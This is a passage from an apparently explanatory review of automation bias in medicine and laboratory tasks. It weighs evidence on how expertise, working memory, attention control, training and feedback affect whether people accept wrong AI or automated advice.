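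Because the clinicians answered before and after the advice, we can estimate how often they gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong (*w* in the simple model). Campagner and colleagues' index of automation bias implies roughly 18% for the specialists and 23% for the trainees. They treat groups with overlapping margins of error as no different. That rule is strict, and a direct comparison might have found a small difference. Even so, the gap is far smaller than the one between the invented expert (30%) and novice (70%).

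Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer more than 60% of the time. Warning these clinicians not to trust the AI too much might have done more harm than good.

The result was different for heart tracings. With advice alone, novices changed their answer on 25% of the tracings and experts on 6%. Most of the novices' changes were improvements, but when the advice was wrong, novices abandoned roughly 40% of their right answers, compared with about 13% for experts. However, only 21 people took part, the AI was wrong on about six of the 20 tracings, and the margins of error overlap here too.

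Campagner and colleagues also divided the clinicians in each experiment into low and high scorers, based on their answers before they saw the advice. The table shows how much the advice improved each group's odds of being right. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled, and 1 means no change.

| Task | Cases per clinician | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of the spine | 12 | 2.75 | 1.33 |
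| Heart tracings, advice alone | 20 | 1.90 | 1.28 |
| Videos of the gut | up to 90 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Knee MRI scans, advice alone | 120, half with advice alone | 1.10 | 1.04 |

Low scorers seem to have gained far more on the X-rays and heart tracings. However, the researchers used the same answers to identify low scorers and to measure their gain, so the difference may partly reflect regression to the mean. A clinician who guesses badly on a few cases is more likely to be classed as a low scorer and also has more wrong answers for the AI to correct. Luck affects a score out of 12 much more than a score out of 90, and the gap between the groups is largest where clinicians judged the fewest cases. Other things also differed (only seven people read the X-rays), but this is the pattern one would expect if much of the apparent benefit to weak clinicians were luck.

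### Average benefit and the response to wrong advice

The most convincing explanation for the apparent conflict is that an average effect combines what people gain from correct advice with what they lose from wrong advice. Someone who follows advice readily gains more and loses more, so the gains and losses can cancel out.

With the better AI, the invented expert in the simple model gained about 4.2 percentage points on average and was right on about 60% of the AI's errors. Suppose a second doctor is equally accurate without the AI but follows it more readily. When the AI is right and she would have been wrong, she adopts its answer 69% of the time. When the AI is wrong and she would have been right, she gives up her answer 60% of the time. She also gains about 4.2 points on average, but she is right on only 34% of the AI's errors. A study that measured only average benefit would find no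 difference between the two doctors.

The worst errors in the chest X-ray data were too rare to have much effect on the average. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by about 0.7 points. When the prediction was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by almost 17 points. The good predictions covered 176,130 judgments and the very bad ones only 371, or fewer than one in 500 of all the judgments in the experiment. If the very bad predictions had done no harm to experienced radiologists and twice the observed harm to the others, the average benefit to the two groups would still have differed by only about 0.06 points, far too little for the study to detect.

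Smaller errors were much more common. About 18% of the judgments involved predictions that were more than 20 points off, so if experienced radiologists had been unaffected by all of these, the averages should have shown a difference. The difference could still have been hidden if those radiologists had also gained less from good predictions, as a sceptical expert would.

Nobody has tested this explanation fully. Yu and colleagues examined the radiologists' experience and the size of the AI's errors separately, but did not report whether bad predictions did more harm to less experienced radiologists. The endoscopy experiment comes closer because it recorded how specialists and trainees responded to wrong advice, and the difference was small. So much of the disagreement comes from the difference between measuring average benefit and measuring responses to wrong advice, but how much experience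 protects users probably also depends on the task.

### Other explanations for the conflict

Dratsch and others chose which mistakes their participants saw, while Yu and colleagues used the AI's real predictions. The effects of real errors are hard to interpret because they may depend on the patients for whom the AI made them. In the chest X-ray data, predictions that were moderately too high made radiologists less accurate than they were without AI, but predictions that were moderately too low made them more accurate. Perhaps radiologists working alone tended to overestimate how likely a disease was, and the low predictions brought their estimates closer to the panel's. Planted errors seldom improve accuracy in this way.

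Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of a bad prediction from that of a difficult patient, and they suggest testing this by giving radiologists artificial predictions. None of these studies showed the same professionals both natural and planted errors, which would be a direct test. But the use of natural errors can't be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues used a commercial program's own false alarms and found a large gap between trainees and neuroradiologists, while the endoscopy experiment used simulated advice and found hardly any gap.

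The range of expertise may matter more. All of the participants in the chest X-ray experiment were professional radiologists, and Yu and colleagues divided them at six years of experience. Kim's trainees had a year or less of neuroradiology. If most of the protection comes from the first few years of training, a comparison between radiologists with four and 15 years in practice would not detect it. This is plausible but untested, and it doesn't fully explain the results of Hedman's eardrum experiment. Participants ranged from medical students to doctors with more than a decade of experience, and the most experienced still gave up nearly half of their right answers.

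Years in practice are also a poor proxy for skill. Yu and colleagues tested a better measure, unaided error, but it didn't reliably predict the average benefit from AI either. Whether skill predicts resistance to wrong advice is a separate question. In the endoscopy experiment, high and low scorers gave up about the same share of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but the experiment covered only one task and used a simulated system.

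Chance could also explain part of the conflict, since the mammogram and aneurysm experiments were small and journals may be more likely to publish studies that find a gap. Repeating the experiments with a few hundred radiologists would settle this better than another review.

Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI on a realistic set of cases before deciding whether to give them access to it. But if the AI is accurate, a realistic set will contain very few serious errors, so the test would show who benefits on average but miss who is easily misled. To find those radiologists, the hospital would have to add cases where the AI is seriously wrong. The hospital should also identify its weaker readers on one set of cases and measure their improvement on another, or it may attribute improvement to the AI that is only due to chance.

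## Laboratory studies of working memory, attention and reasoning style

Years in practice poorly predicted which radiologists AI would help or harm. Psychologists who study automation have instead looked at more general abilities, such as how much people can hold in mind and how well they control their attention. They usually give participants a task unfamiliar to all of them, so that nobody can catch errors through domain expertise.

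### The tests and the task

In standard tests of working memory, people have to remember things while doing another task. In an early version, which Richmond et al. (2021) describe, participants judged whether sentences were true and had to remember the last word of each one. A later version, operation span, uses arithmetic instead of sentences. People alternate between solving a simple sum and seeing a letter, then recall the letters in order. Their score is the number of letters in perfectly recalled sequences, so someone who recalls only three five-letter sequences perfectly scores 15 out of 75.

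Attention control is the ability to focus on what matters for a goal and ignore distractions. In the antisaccade test, something flashes on one side of a screen and a letter appears on the other. People have to resist looking at the flash in order to read the letter.

In a typical task, from *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016), participants saw a map with three friendly and three enemy units and had to find the closest friendly-enemy pair within a time limit, while also watching for a radio call sign. An aid gave them the distances, which were wrong in four of every 20 rounds. Participants could catch these errors by looking at the map. One version of the aid listed all nine possible pairs, and the other showed only the three it ranked closest. The two versions differed in what researchers call the degree of automation, which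 is how much of the work the aid takes over.

### Wrong advice from an aid that does more of the work

The more of a task an aid takes over, the more people tend to gain when it is right and lose when it is wrong. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance* (Textor, 2020) shows it clearly. In one version of its task, 83 people matched taxis to customers with an aid that was right 80% of the time. The table gives their accuracy with only three taxis and three customers.

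| What the aid showed | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All distances, unsorted | 69% | 73% |
| The best three pairs | 78% | 75% |
| The best pair only | 88% | 64% |

With six taxis and six customers, the pattern disappeared, so it may depend on how busy people are.

Working memory could plausibly affect how much performance falls when an aid gives wrong advice. Someone checking the aid's suggestion has to hold one distance in mind while comparing it with others, and if the aid gives only an answer, they have to do the whole comparison from scratch. Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin found this effect in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, an experiment from catlab, a laboratory at Clemson University. Wrong advice reduced performance more as the aid took over more of the decision, especially among people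 with lower working memory, who also trusted the aid more.

The pattern was different in older people. Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*, found that those with higher working memory did better when the aid was right. When it was wrong, everyone did poorly regardless of working memory, and a higher degree of automation did not make their performance worse. Perhaps the task was too hard without help for even the most capable of them. Textor suggests other reasons, including a light workload, an aid that never took over enough of the decision, and an unfamiliar military setting.

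Leidheiser tested the idea most directly, in 40 students and 42 people with an average age of 70. He measured each person's complacency with the aid that showed three pairs, by combining how much less accurate they were when it was wrong with how little extra time they took. After he adjusted for age, working memory explained only 1.3% of the differences in complacency. The slight trend even ran the wrong way, with higher scorers a little more complacent, though that could easily be chance. A study of 82 people has roughly a four in five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 but less than an even chance of detecting one of 0.20, so a modest effect could have escaped him. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of the variation that one measure explains in another.)

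Age does not explain the disagreement. Leidheiser found that working memory predicted older people's overall accuracy, with correlations of about 0.43 and 0.34 for the two versions of the aid, but did not predict students' accuracy. Textor found the reverse, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.34 among students in some conditions and no reliable correlation among older people. Each age group had only about 40 people, and with so few, a true correlation of 0.30 would reach statistical significance only about half the time. A study could therefore easily find the correlation in one group and miss it in the other by chance.

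Those correlations also combine rounds with right and wrong advice, and the advice was right in 80% of rounds. They suggest that people with better working memory are somewhat better at the task, but not that they are better at catching the aid's mistakes. The evidence for that narrower claim comes mainly from Rovira and colleagues. Evidence from several kinds of task would be stronger, but all four of these experiments used versions of the same matching game and came from the same Clemson laboratory.

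### A gene variant and automation bias

In an earlier experiment with this kind of game, *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) studied a gene for an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine, both of which affect working memory. They tested 795 people for two variants of the gene and selected 100 aged 18 to 28. Half had the combination that goes with low enzyme activity, and so probably with more dopamine relative to norepinephrine. The other half had the opposite combination.

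Participants had ten seconds to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. They did this alone, then with an aid that was always right, and then with one that was right 80% of the time. They could click a button to see the distances the aid's suggestion was based on.

| | Accuracy with low enzyme activity | Accuracy with high enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
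| Aid that was always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| 80% aid, when right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 80% aid, when wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Unlike Leidheiser's experiment, this one also tested people without any aid, and the two groups scored nearly the same. The 11-point gap therefore seems to come from how they responded to wrong advice rather than from skill at the task. The low-activity group did at least as well with wrong advice as it had alone. The high-activity group lost about seven points, or roughly 9% of the answers it would otherwise have got right. Everyone had more practice by the time the wrong advice began, so the true loss was probably larger.

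The low-activity group also clicked the button more than twice as often as the other group when the aid was wrong, but no more often when it was right. A general habit of checking would have led to more clicks in both cases, so they must have suspected that something was wrong before they clicked. Their advantage seems to lie in noticing the conflict, which then prompts them to check.

Parasuraman and colleagues think working memory explains the link, but they had no working memory scores for these participants, so they couldn't test this. The group difference accounted for about 12% of the variation in accuracy when the advice was wrong. The gene would explain much less in the general population, because the researchers had picked people from the two genetic extremes, about one in eight of those they tested, and most people fall in between. Even between the extremes, the result implies that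 a randomly chosen member of the high-activity group would do better than one from the low-activity group about 30% of the time.

The researchers say that others need to replicate the result, preferably in larger samples, before anyone draws firm conclusions about using genes to select or train people. Their caution is justified, because small studies of a single gene have often failed to replicate. They also note that pooled data showed only weak and inconsistent links between working memory and COMT, another dopamine-related gene. The pattern of checking in this study is therefore more informative than the genetic result.

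### Storage or attention

If the advantage lies in noticing a conflict, memory may be the wrong thing to measure. Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023), in *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors*, argue that working memory tests measure both storage and attention control. For example, people who have to remember letters while doing sums must store the letters and keep them in mind while the sums compete for their attention. A high score could reflect either ability, so a correlation with the score does not show which one protects people from an aid's mistakes.

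If people miss errors because of limited working memory storage, a screen that shows every distance in one place should help. If they miss errors because of poor attention control, the extra numbers might only distract them, and a screen with less on it would help more.

Draheim, Pak and colleagues (2022), in *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks*, review several studies in which attention control predicted behaviour better than working memory did. *Paying Attention to Trust* describes earlier results on working memory and automation as mixed, and cites a 2019 study that linked attention control to performance. The case for attention control is plausible, but some of its main advocates also developed the new tests. A more recent review by Lee et al. (2026) is more guarded, concluding that effects of working memory often reflect attention control, but to a degree that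 varies by type of task.

*An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), a US Air Force meta-analysis, pooled correlations from earlier studies to find out which abilities recruits would need for jobs with automated systems. Its results seem at first to favour working memory.

| Ability | Correlation with performance using automation | Correlation with monitoring | Correlation with multitasking |
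|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability | 0.52 | – | – |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Attention control | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Fluid intelligence (solving new problems) | – | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Attention control comes lower in every column, but the comparison isn't fair. The studies tested working memory but mostly measured attention control by asking people how well they concentrate, and people who are easily distracted may not know it.

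For safety, the ranking matters less than the outcome used, because overall performance is a poor measure of how people respond to wrong advice. In the gene experiment, the groups were 11 points apart when the aid was wrong but only about two points apart over all the rounds with the 80% aid. A test that predicted overall performance very well could therefore miss the people whom errors mislead most. The correlation for spatial ability is probably high partly because many of the tasks involved maps and moving vehicles. Spatial ability would probably matter less to someone reading a chatbot's advice about a rash.

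Multitasking ability may also matter. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examines whether it changes the benefits and costs of supervising imperfect automation in simulated air traffic control. In *Less is More*, Greenwell-Barnden (2023) proposed testing a related question, whether people's multitasking ability predicts how they perform with an aid designed to support that ability. Weak multitaskers could easily get both the benefits and the costs, because an aid that takes over part of the multitasking should help them most while it works, but when it fails they have to take back the work they are worst at.

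### Need for cognition and cognitive reflection

People with equal ability may differ in how inclined they are to use it. Need for cognition, measured with a questionnaire, is how much someone enjoys and seeks out demanding thought. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to question an answer that comes easily to mind. The usual test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Critical-thinking tests are broader and ask people to judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence.

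A user with a high need for cognition may be more willing to look up a claim, while a reflective user may be quicker to doubt a fluent answer that feels right. Dual-process theories predict that both would accept wrong advice less often. But neither trait gives users knowledge they lack. In the prescribing experiment, many students opened the right page and still missed the danger.

The dermatology experiment weakly supports the prediction. Participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to be classified as deferential, but that classification partly reflects how well people diagnose without help.

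A better test would record each person's own answer first and then give them both right and wrong advice, because a thoughtful sceptic may reject both. Suppose two users are each right 70% of the time alone, and their AI is right 90% of the time. When the AI is wrong, the reflective user gives up 30% of her right answers (*w* in the simple model) and the trusting user gives up 60%. When the AI is right, the reflective user corrects 50% of her wrong answers (*c*) and the trusting user corrects 80%. The reflective user is then right more often on the AI's errors (49% compared with 28%), but the trusting user is more accurate overall (about 87% compared with 81%). If need for cognition worked like this, people with more of it would adopt fewer of the AI's mistakes but miss many corrections. If it instead helped people tell right advice from wrong, reflective users would correct as many of their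 errors as trusting ones. In both cases the trait would go with accepting less wrong advice, so that correlation alone can't show which is true.

### From a control room to a chatbot

The control tasks are useful for studying mental ability because everyone has the information needed to catch the error. The map shows the distances, and participants can compare them without specialist knowledge. People reading a chatbot's answer often lack the knowledge they need to catch an error. A patient with a good working memory may still not know that double vision can be a sign of stroke. Differences in mental ability are therefore likely to explain less of who catches a chatbot's errors than of who catches errors in the laboratory.

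Time pressure also differs. Students in these experiments had between 10 and 13 seconds to decide, while a patient at home can reread a reply, write down the options and sleep on it. This reduces the load on working memory, though a long answer with five possible conditions and a warning at the end adds some back. A nurse who consults a chatbot between interruptions is in a position much closer to the students'.

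The prescribing experiment suggested that a lack of mental capacity may not be why people accept errors, even under pressure. People who don't suspect an error have no reason to use the capacity they have.

The lumberjack effect seems more likely to carry over, because it depends on how much of the work the user has done before the error appears. Someone who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis and gets a single confident answer is like the participants who saw only the best pair. A list of options keeps the user more involved, but many people in the Oxford chatbot trial had no way to choose between the conditions on their list comparable to measuring the alternatives on a map, as Textor's participants could.

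### Selecting users by test

Brady and colleagues suggest that working memory tests might be especially useful for selecting staff. If the correlation of 0.43 holds and an employer accepts the top half of applicants by working memory, about 64% of those accepted would be in the top half for performance with automation, compared with 50% under random selection. This improvement is useful if the employer must reject half of the applicants anyway. But about 36% of those rejected would also have been in the top half for performance, and the figures don't show who would catch the system's errors.

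The tests could also exclude older people who handle wrong advice about as well as younger people do. Leidheiser's students scored 38 on average for working memory, and his older participants scored 23. If the scores followed a bell curve, a pass mark of 30 would admit about 72% of the students and 33% of the older people. Yet when the aid was wrong, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 40% and 39% with one version of the aid and 44% each with the other. The older participants had 20 seconds to answer and the students had ten, so older people might not do as well in a job that demands instant decisions.

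Pak, McLaughlin and Engle say that their own tests of attention control take only about ten minutes together and may be less culture-bound, which could make them fairer. Before using them, an employer would still have to show that the scores predict how people respond to wrong advice in the job in question.

Testing people on the task itself seems more promising. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, participants first judged whether pairs of aircraft were on course to conflict, then supervised automation that made these judgments. Those who were better at the manual task intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed, as one would expect from their greater unaided accuracy, but manual skill left much of the variation in performance unexplained. Applicants are also more likely to accept a test that resembles the work than one that asks them to remember letters.

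Some of that variation may be within each person over time, which a single selection test can't measure. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* looked at how often people resolved conflicts that the automation had missed. People with a heavier workload than others were no worse at this. But people were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each one-unit rise in workload above their own average, and 1.4 times less likely for each such rise in fatigue.

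Selecting users by test can't protect the public, since anyone can open a chatbot without taking one. For older users, Pak and colleagues recommend changing the system instead, so that it makes the automation's errors more obvious and suggests how to recover from them.

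## Trials of training and learning from feedback

A hospital can teach its staff how an AI system works and where it fails, though it can do little to improve their working memory. Several studies have tested doctors or students after such teaching. In others, people had to learn by seeing what happened when they followed or ignored the AI.

### What an AI course can change

Before two trials in Pakistan, participating doctors completed a 20-hour course on AI. It covered what language models can do, how to word requests to get better answers (prompt engineering) and how to evaluate the replies critically. According to the Lahore University of Management Sciences, whose researchers led the work, this included recognising when the AI is wrong. The trials' entry rules required only ten hours of training, according to the registration of one, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*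 (Akhtar, 2025), and the public record of the other, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. The second trial also required hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content.

Each part of such a course should help in a different way. Learning to write better prompts should make the AI's replies more accurate. Learning how chatbots fail should make doctors suspicious of the parts of a reply that are likely to be wrong, such as cited references. A checking procedure, such as looking up every dose, can catch errors even when nothing seems wrong. Medical training, by contrast, improves doctors' own answers, which they compare with the AI's.

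The invented novice from the simple model helps show why the distinction matters. He is right 60% of the time alone, and his AI is right 90% of the time. Before training, he adopts right advice 80% of the time when his own answer was wrong (*c*), and gives up a right answer 70% of the time when the advice is wrong (*w*).

| Effect of training | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy |
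|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 18% | 84.6% |
| More medical knowledge (unaided accuracy rises to 75%) | 95% | 22.5% | 87.8% |
| General distrust of AI (*c* falls to 0.6 and *w* to 0.5) | 84% | 30% | 78.6% |
| Better detection of wrong advice (*w* falls to 0.5) | 92% | 30% | 85.8% |

A course that only made him distrustful would protect him from the AI's errors just as well as a course that taught him to detect them, but it would also make him reject so much good advice that his overall accuracy would fall by 6 points. A trial of training therefore has to include both right and wrong advice, or researchers could mistake distrust for skill. The table probably understates the value of medical knowledge, because its figures are calculated as if he would still give up 70% of his right answers however much he learned.

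### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. They intended the errors to be subtle but clinically important, and thought trained doctors should be able to spot them.

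Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. The scoring rules in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave doctors points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

Doctors who had error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who had the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8.3 to 19.7. The diagnosis doctors thought most likely was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

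These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only these participants, their scores on those cases fell by about 40 points.

The groups may not have done equally well on the other three cases, though. A doctor who spots a mistake in one recommendation may distrust the next one, even if it is right. Some of the 14 points could therefore come from doctors who noticed the errors and became too sceptical. The average score can't separate this from the effect of accepting wrong advice, and the two problems need different training.

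The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice but not that it is worse than no advice. Flawed advice could still be better than no advice, because a recommendation with one subtle mistake may also list useful tests and plausible alternatives.

Sánchez reasonably cites this trial as evidence that wrong advice can mislead even physicians trained in AI literacy. The trial doesn't show that the training was useless, because untrained doctors might have lost 10 points or 25.

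### Trained doctors with and without AI

The other Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether trained doctors do better with a language model than without one. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and 58 doctors completed it. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4o. Those with the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the others, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups spent about the same time on each case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

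American doctors gained almost nothing from AI in an earlier trial with a similar design. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians in late 2023 and gave half of them access to GPT-4. The researchers provided no training course, and 29 of the 50 said they had used the chatbot never, once or less than once a month.

| | Goh and colleagues | Pakistani trial |
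|---|---|---|
| AI course | None | 20 hours |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Score without AI | 74% | 42.6% |
| Score with AI | 76% | 71.4% |
| Score of the AI alone | 92% | about 83% |

The Pakistani doctors gained almost 29 points and the American doctors gained 2, though the American scores are medians and the Pakistani ones are averages. The course may explain part of the difference. The Pakistani doctors had much more room to improve, but that doesn't explain everything, because they also closed about 71% of the gap between their colleagues without AI and the model alone, while the American doctors closed about 11%.

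Prompting is one plausible reason. Goh and colleagues refined their prompt over several attempts before testing GPT-4 alone, whereas the doctors wrote theirs with little practice. They suggest training in prompting might help. A follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, instead tested a system with built-in instructions for working with a doctor.

If skill with chatbots were the main explanation, experienced users should gain more. In the American trial, doctors who used the chatbot more than once a month gained about 5 points from it, while the rest gained nothing, but the margins of error are so wide that the difference is weak evidence. The pattern in Pakistan seems to have been the opposite. AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas*, a secondary account, reports larger gains among doctors who seldom used language models and those with less than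 8.5 years' experience. The course may have helped the inexperienced users catch up, or they may have been weaker at diagnosis and so had more to gain.

The two trials also used different cases, and the Pakistani doctors may have deferred to the model more because they found their cases harder. Doctors who defer would gain a lot from good advice, with or without a course, but would also lose a lot from bad advice, as the trial with planted errors found. A course that makes doctors more willing to use AI could therefore raise their average score while making them more likely to follow its mistakes.

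LUMS also reports that the doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. If so, a course could teach doctors to look for what the AI misses. But ordinary variation in the doctors' scores might produce a similar figure. If their scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is about what the other trial found, they would beat a model that always scored 11.5 points above their average about a third of the time.

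At least two randomised trials have tested AI assistance in open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and the Pakistani trial in *Nature Health* had a strongly positive result. Sánchez's review describes Goh and colleagues' trial as the only one and concludes that AI assistance has not improved this kind of work. The evidence is less discouraging than the review suggests, though both trials used written cases rather than patients.

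### The missing comparison

The two Pakistani trials compared access to AI with no access, and good advice with bad. Every doctor in both trials had taken a training course, so neither trial can measure what the training added. LUMS's claim that training in how to evaluate AI output is essential for safe adoption may well be true, but these trials did not test it.

A trial could measure the effect of training by randomly assigning half of the doctors to take the course, then randomly giving half of each group flawed advice. Suppose errors in the advice lowered untrained doctors' scores by 14 points and the course halved that drop. If scores varied as much as they did among the 44 doctors, the trial would need about 240 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

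In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (2026), 326 physicians from 39 countries took a multiple-choice test without AI, watched a 1.5-hour online course, and then took a similar test with ChatGPT (GPT-4). The course told them to examine the AI's answers and reasoning rather than accept them. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the pass mark of 80% rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. There was no untrained group, so even with this larger sample we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the course and how much from using ChatGPT.

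The physicians received the course and access to ChatGPT at the same time, so either could have produced the improvement. Someone who skipped the course and copied ChatGPT's answers might have improved just as much. Only 326 of the 1,665 eligible physicians finished, so the participants were unusually persistent.

Participants had more confidence in the AI's accuracy by the end. This might be good for physicians who had underrated it, but the researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show whether the new confidence was justified or made wrong answers more persuasive. The researchers considered an untrained group impractical because people joined the study to take the course. Offering that group the course after the final test would partly solve this problem.

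### Learning from patients who recover

A doctor who works with an AI system for months might learn its weaknesses without formal training. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with physicians. In the first, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 fictional patients who had an invented rare disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

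In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the classification did not predict who would benefit. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. After seeing all 60 patients, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the less sensitive ones.

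The physicians were therefore almost exactly right, on average, about the patients for whom the AI had predicted little benefit. They overrated the drug for the others, perhaps because they had left so few of them untreated. A typical physician left about 13 of the 30 less sensitive patients untreated, enough to notice that some recovered anyway. She left only about three of the highly sensitive patients untreated, and there was roughly an even chance that none of them recovered. If none did, she would have seen about 70% recover with the drug and nobody recover without it, so a rating of 70 would have looked correct.

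Vinas and colleagues likewise attribute the different ratings to the different numbers of doses, though they say their design can't prove it. Doctors may therefore need to be trained to look for evidence they would miss by following the AI's advice. Telling them to pay more attention to results would not be enough if they seldom see what happens to patients treated differently.

Sixty patients were also too few for any one physician to be sure that the labels were worthless. Even a careful comparison of recovery rates between the two groups of treated patients would have had a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. But chance alone would not have pushed the physicians' ratings, taken together, in the direction the AI predicted, so the labels did bias their judgments.

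In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians generally failed to realise it. This failure is harder to excuse, because they needed only to notice that untreated patients did just as well.

Scepticism about AI did not protect the physicians in the first experiment either. Those who viewed AI less favourably, or rated this system as less reliable, did not differ significantly in how they gave the drug. Anonymous internet users had made much the same errors in an earlier version of the experiment. The disease was invented, so medical knowledge was no help, and the comparison is better evidence of how physicians learn from outcomes than of the protection expertise gives them in their own field.

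### Learning from quiz answers

Feedback seems to have worked better in two trivia tournaments that Gor, Sung and colleagues organised for *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI partners from 16 systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The systems answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. On bonus questions, each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI partners with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

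Teams' inaccuracies fell from 28% to 18% across the bonus rounds. Players may have learned which systems to trust, and on which subjects. But some of the improvement may have come from other changes between rounds. Players could switch to better AI partners before each round, the new themes may have had easier questions, and weaker teams dropped out before the playoffs.

The tournaments also tested more directly whether players learned when to trust an AI. On some questions, an AI partner could answer without asking its team, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute a partner for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting partners than they would have by leaving them active, and together the eight captured 79% of the largest possible gain.

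However, 73% of the decisions to mute the AI came later than they should have, by which time the team might already have lost points because of it. The players learned from the AI's mistakes, so they had to see some first. That is acceptable in a quiz, but in a hospital each of those mistakes could affect a patient.

Practice also didn't stop players from being misled when an AI agreed with them. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its AI partners gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to use correct advice that was available 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this error, which resembles the correlation neglect described earlier.

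Several differences could explain why the quiz players learned more than Vinas's physicians. The quiz had clear right answers, and players could learn that an AI was wrong even if they had ignored it. The physicians saw only the result of the treatment they chose, and even the right treatment often had a bad outcome. In much of medicine, feedback is closer to what the physicians received. A doctor who sends a patient home on an AI's advice may never hear that another hospital later found a stroke.

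The quiz systems also made many mistakes. If a doctor consults an AI ten times a day and it is wrong once in 100 cases, she gets a wrong answer about once every two working weeks. Even if she always finds out, it could take her months to recognise what the errors have in common.

### Warnings and practice cases

Teachers can give users some of that practice before mistakes affect patients. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), Hayden, Blanco and colleagues gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a diagnostic case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and didn't change for 94.

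The weakest students gained the most. As with the weaker radiologists discussed earlier, some of this could be luck, particularly since each student had only one case. Students with the lowest scores also had the most room to improve and the least room to get worse.

Students whose accuracy rose or fell reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy didn't change. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. That may be true, but students' ratings of how much the AI influenced them don't measure whether they thought the influence was helpful.

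Every student heard the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether the lecture reduced the number of students whose answers got worse. The exercise's practical value may come from the discussion that Hayden and colleagues recommend holding afterwards, when a teacher can explain why the chatbot's suggestion was wrong and what in the case should have made the students doubt it.

Long before chatbots, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training does not prevent automation bias. The trial with planted errors is consistent with this, since doctors were still vulnerable after a 20-hour course. But training might reduce the bias without eliminating it, and a course that halved the number of errors doctors accepted would be worth having.

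The case against simple warnings, which don't identify the wrong advice, is stronger. Virginia Tech Carilion's *The Real Risk*, which discusses an article in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that generic warnings don't stop trainees from accepting wrong recommendations. The students in Skitka's study received such a warning and still followed most of the aid's false directives.

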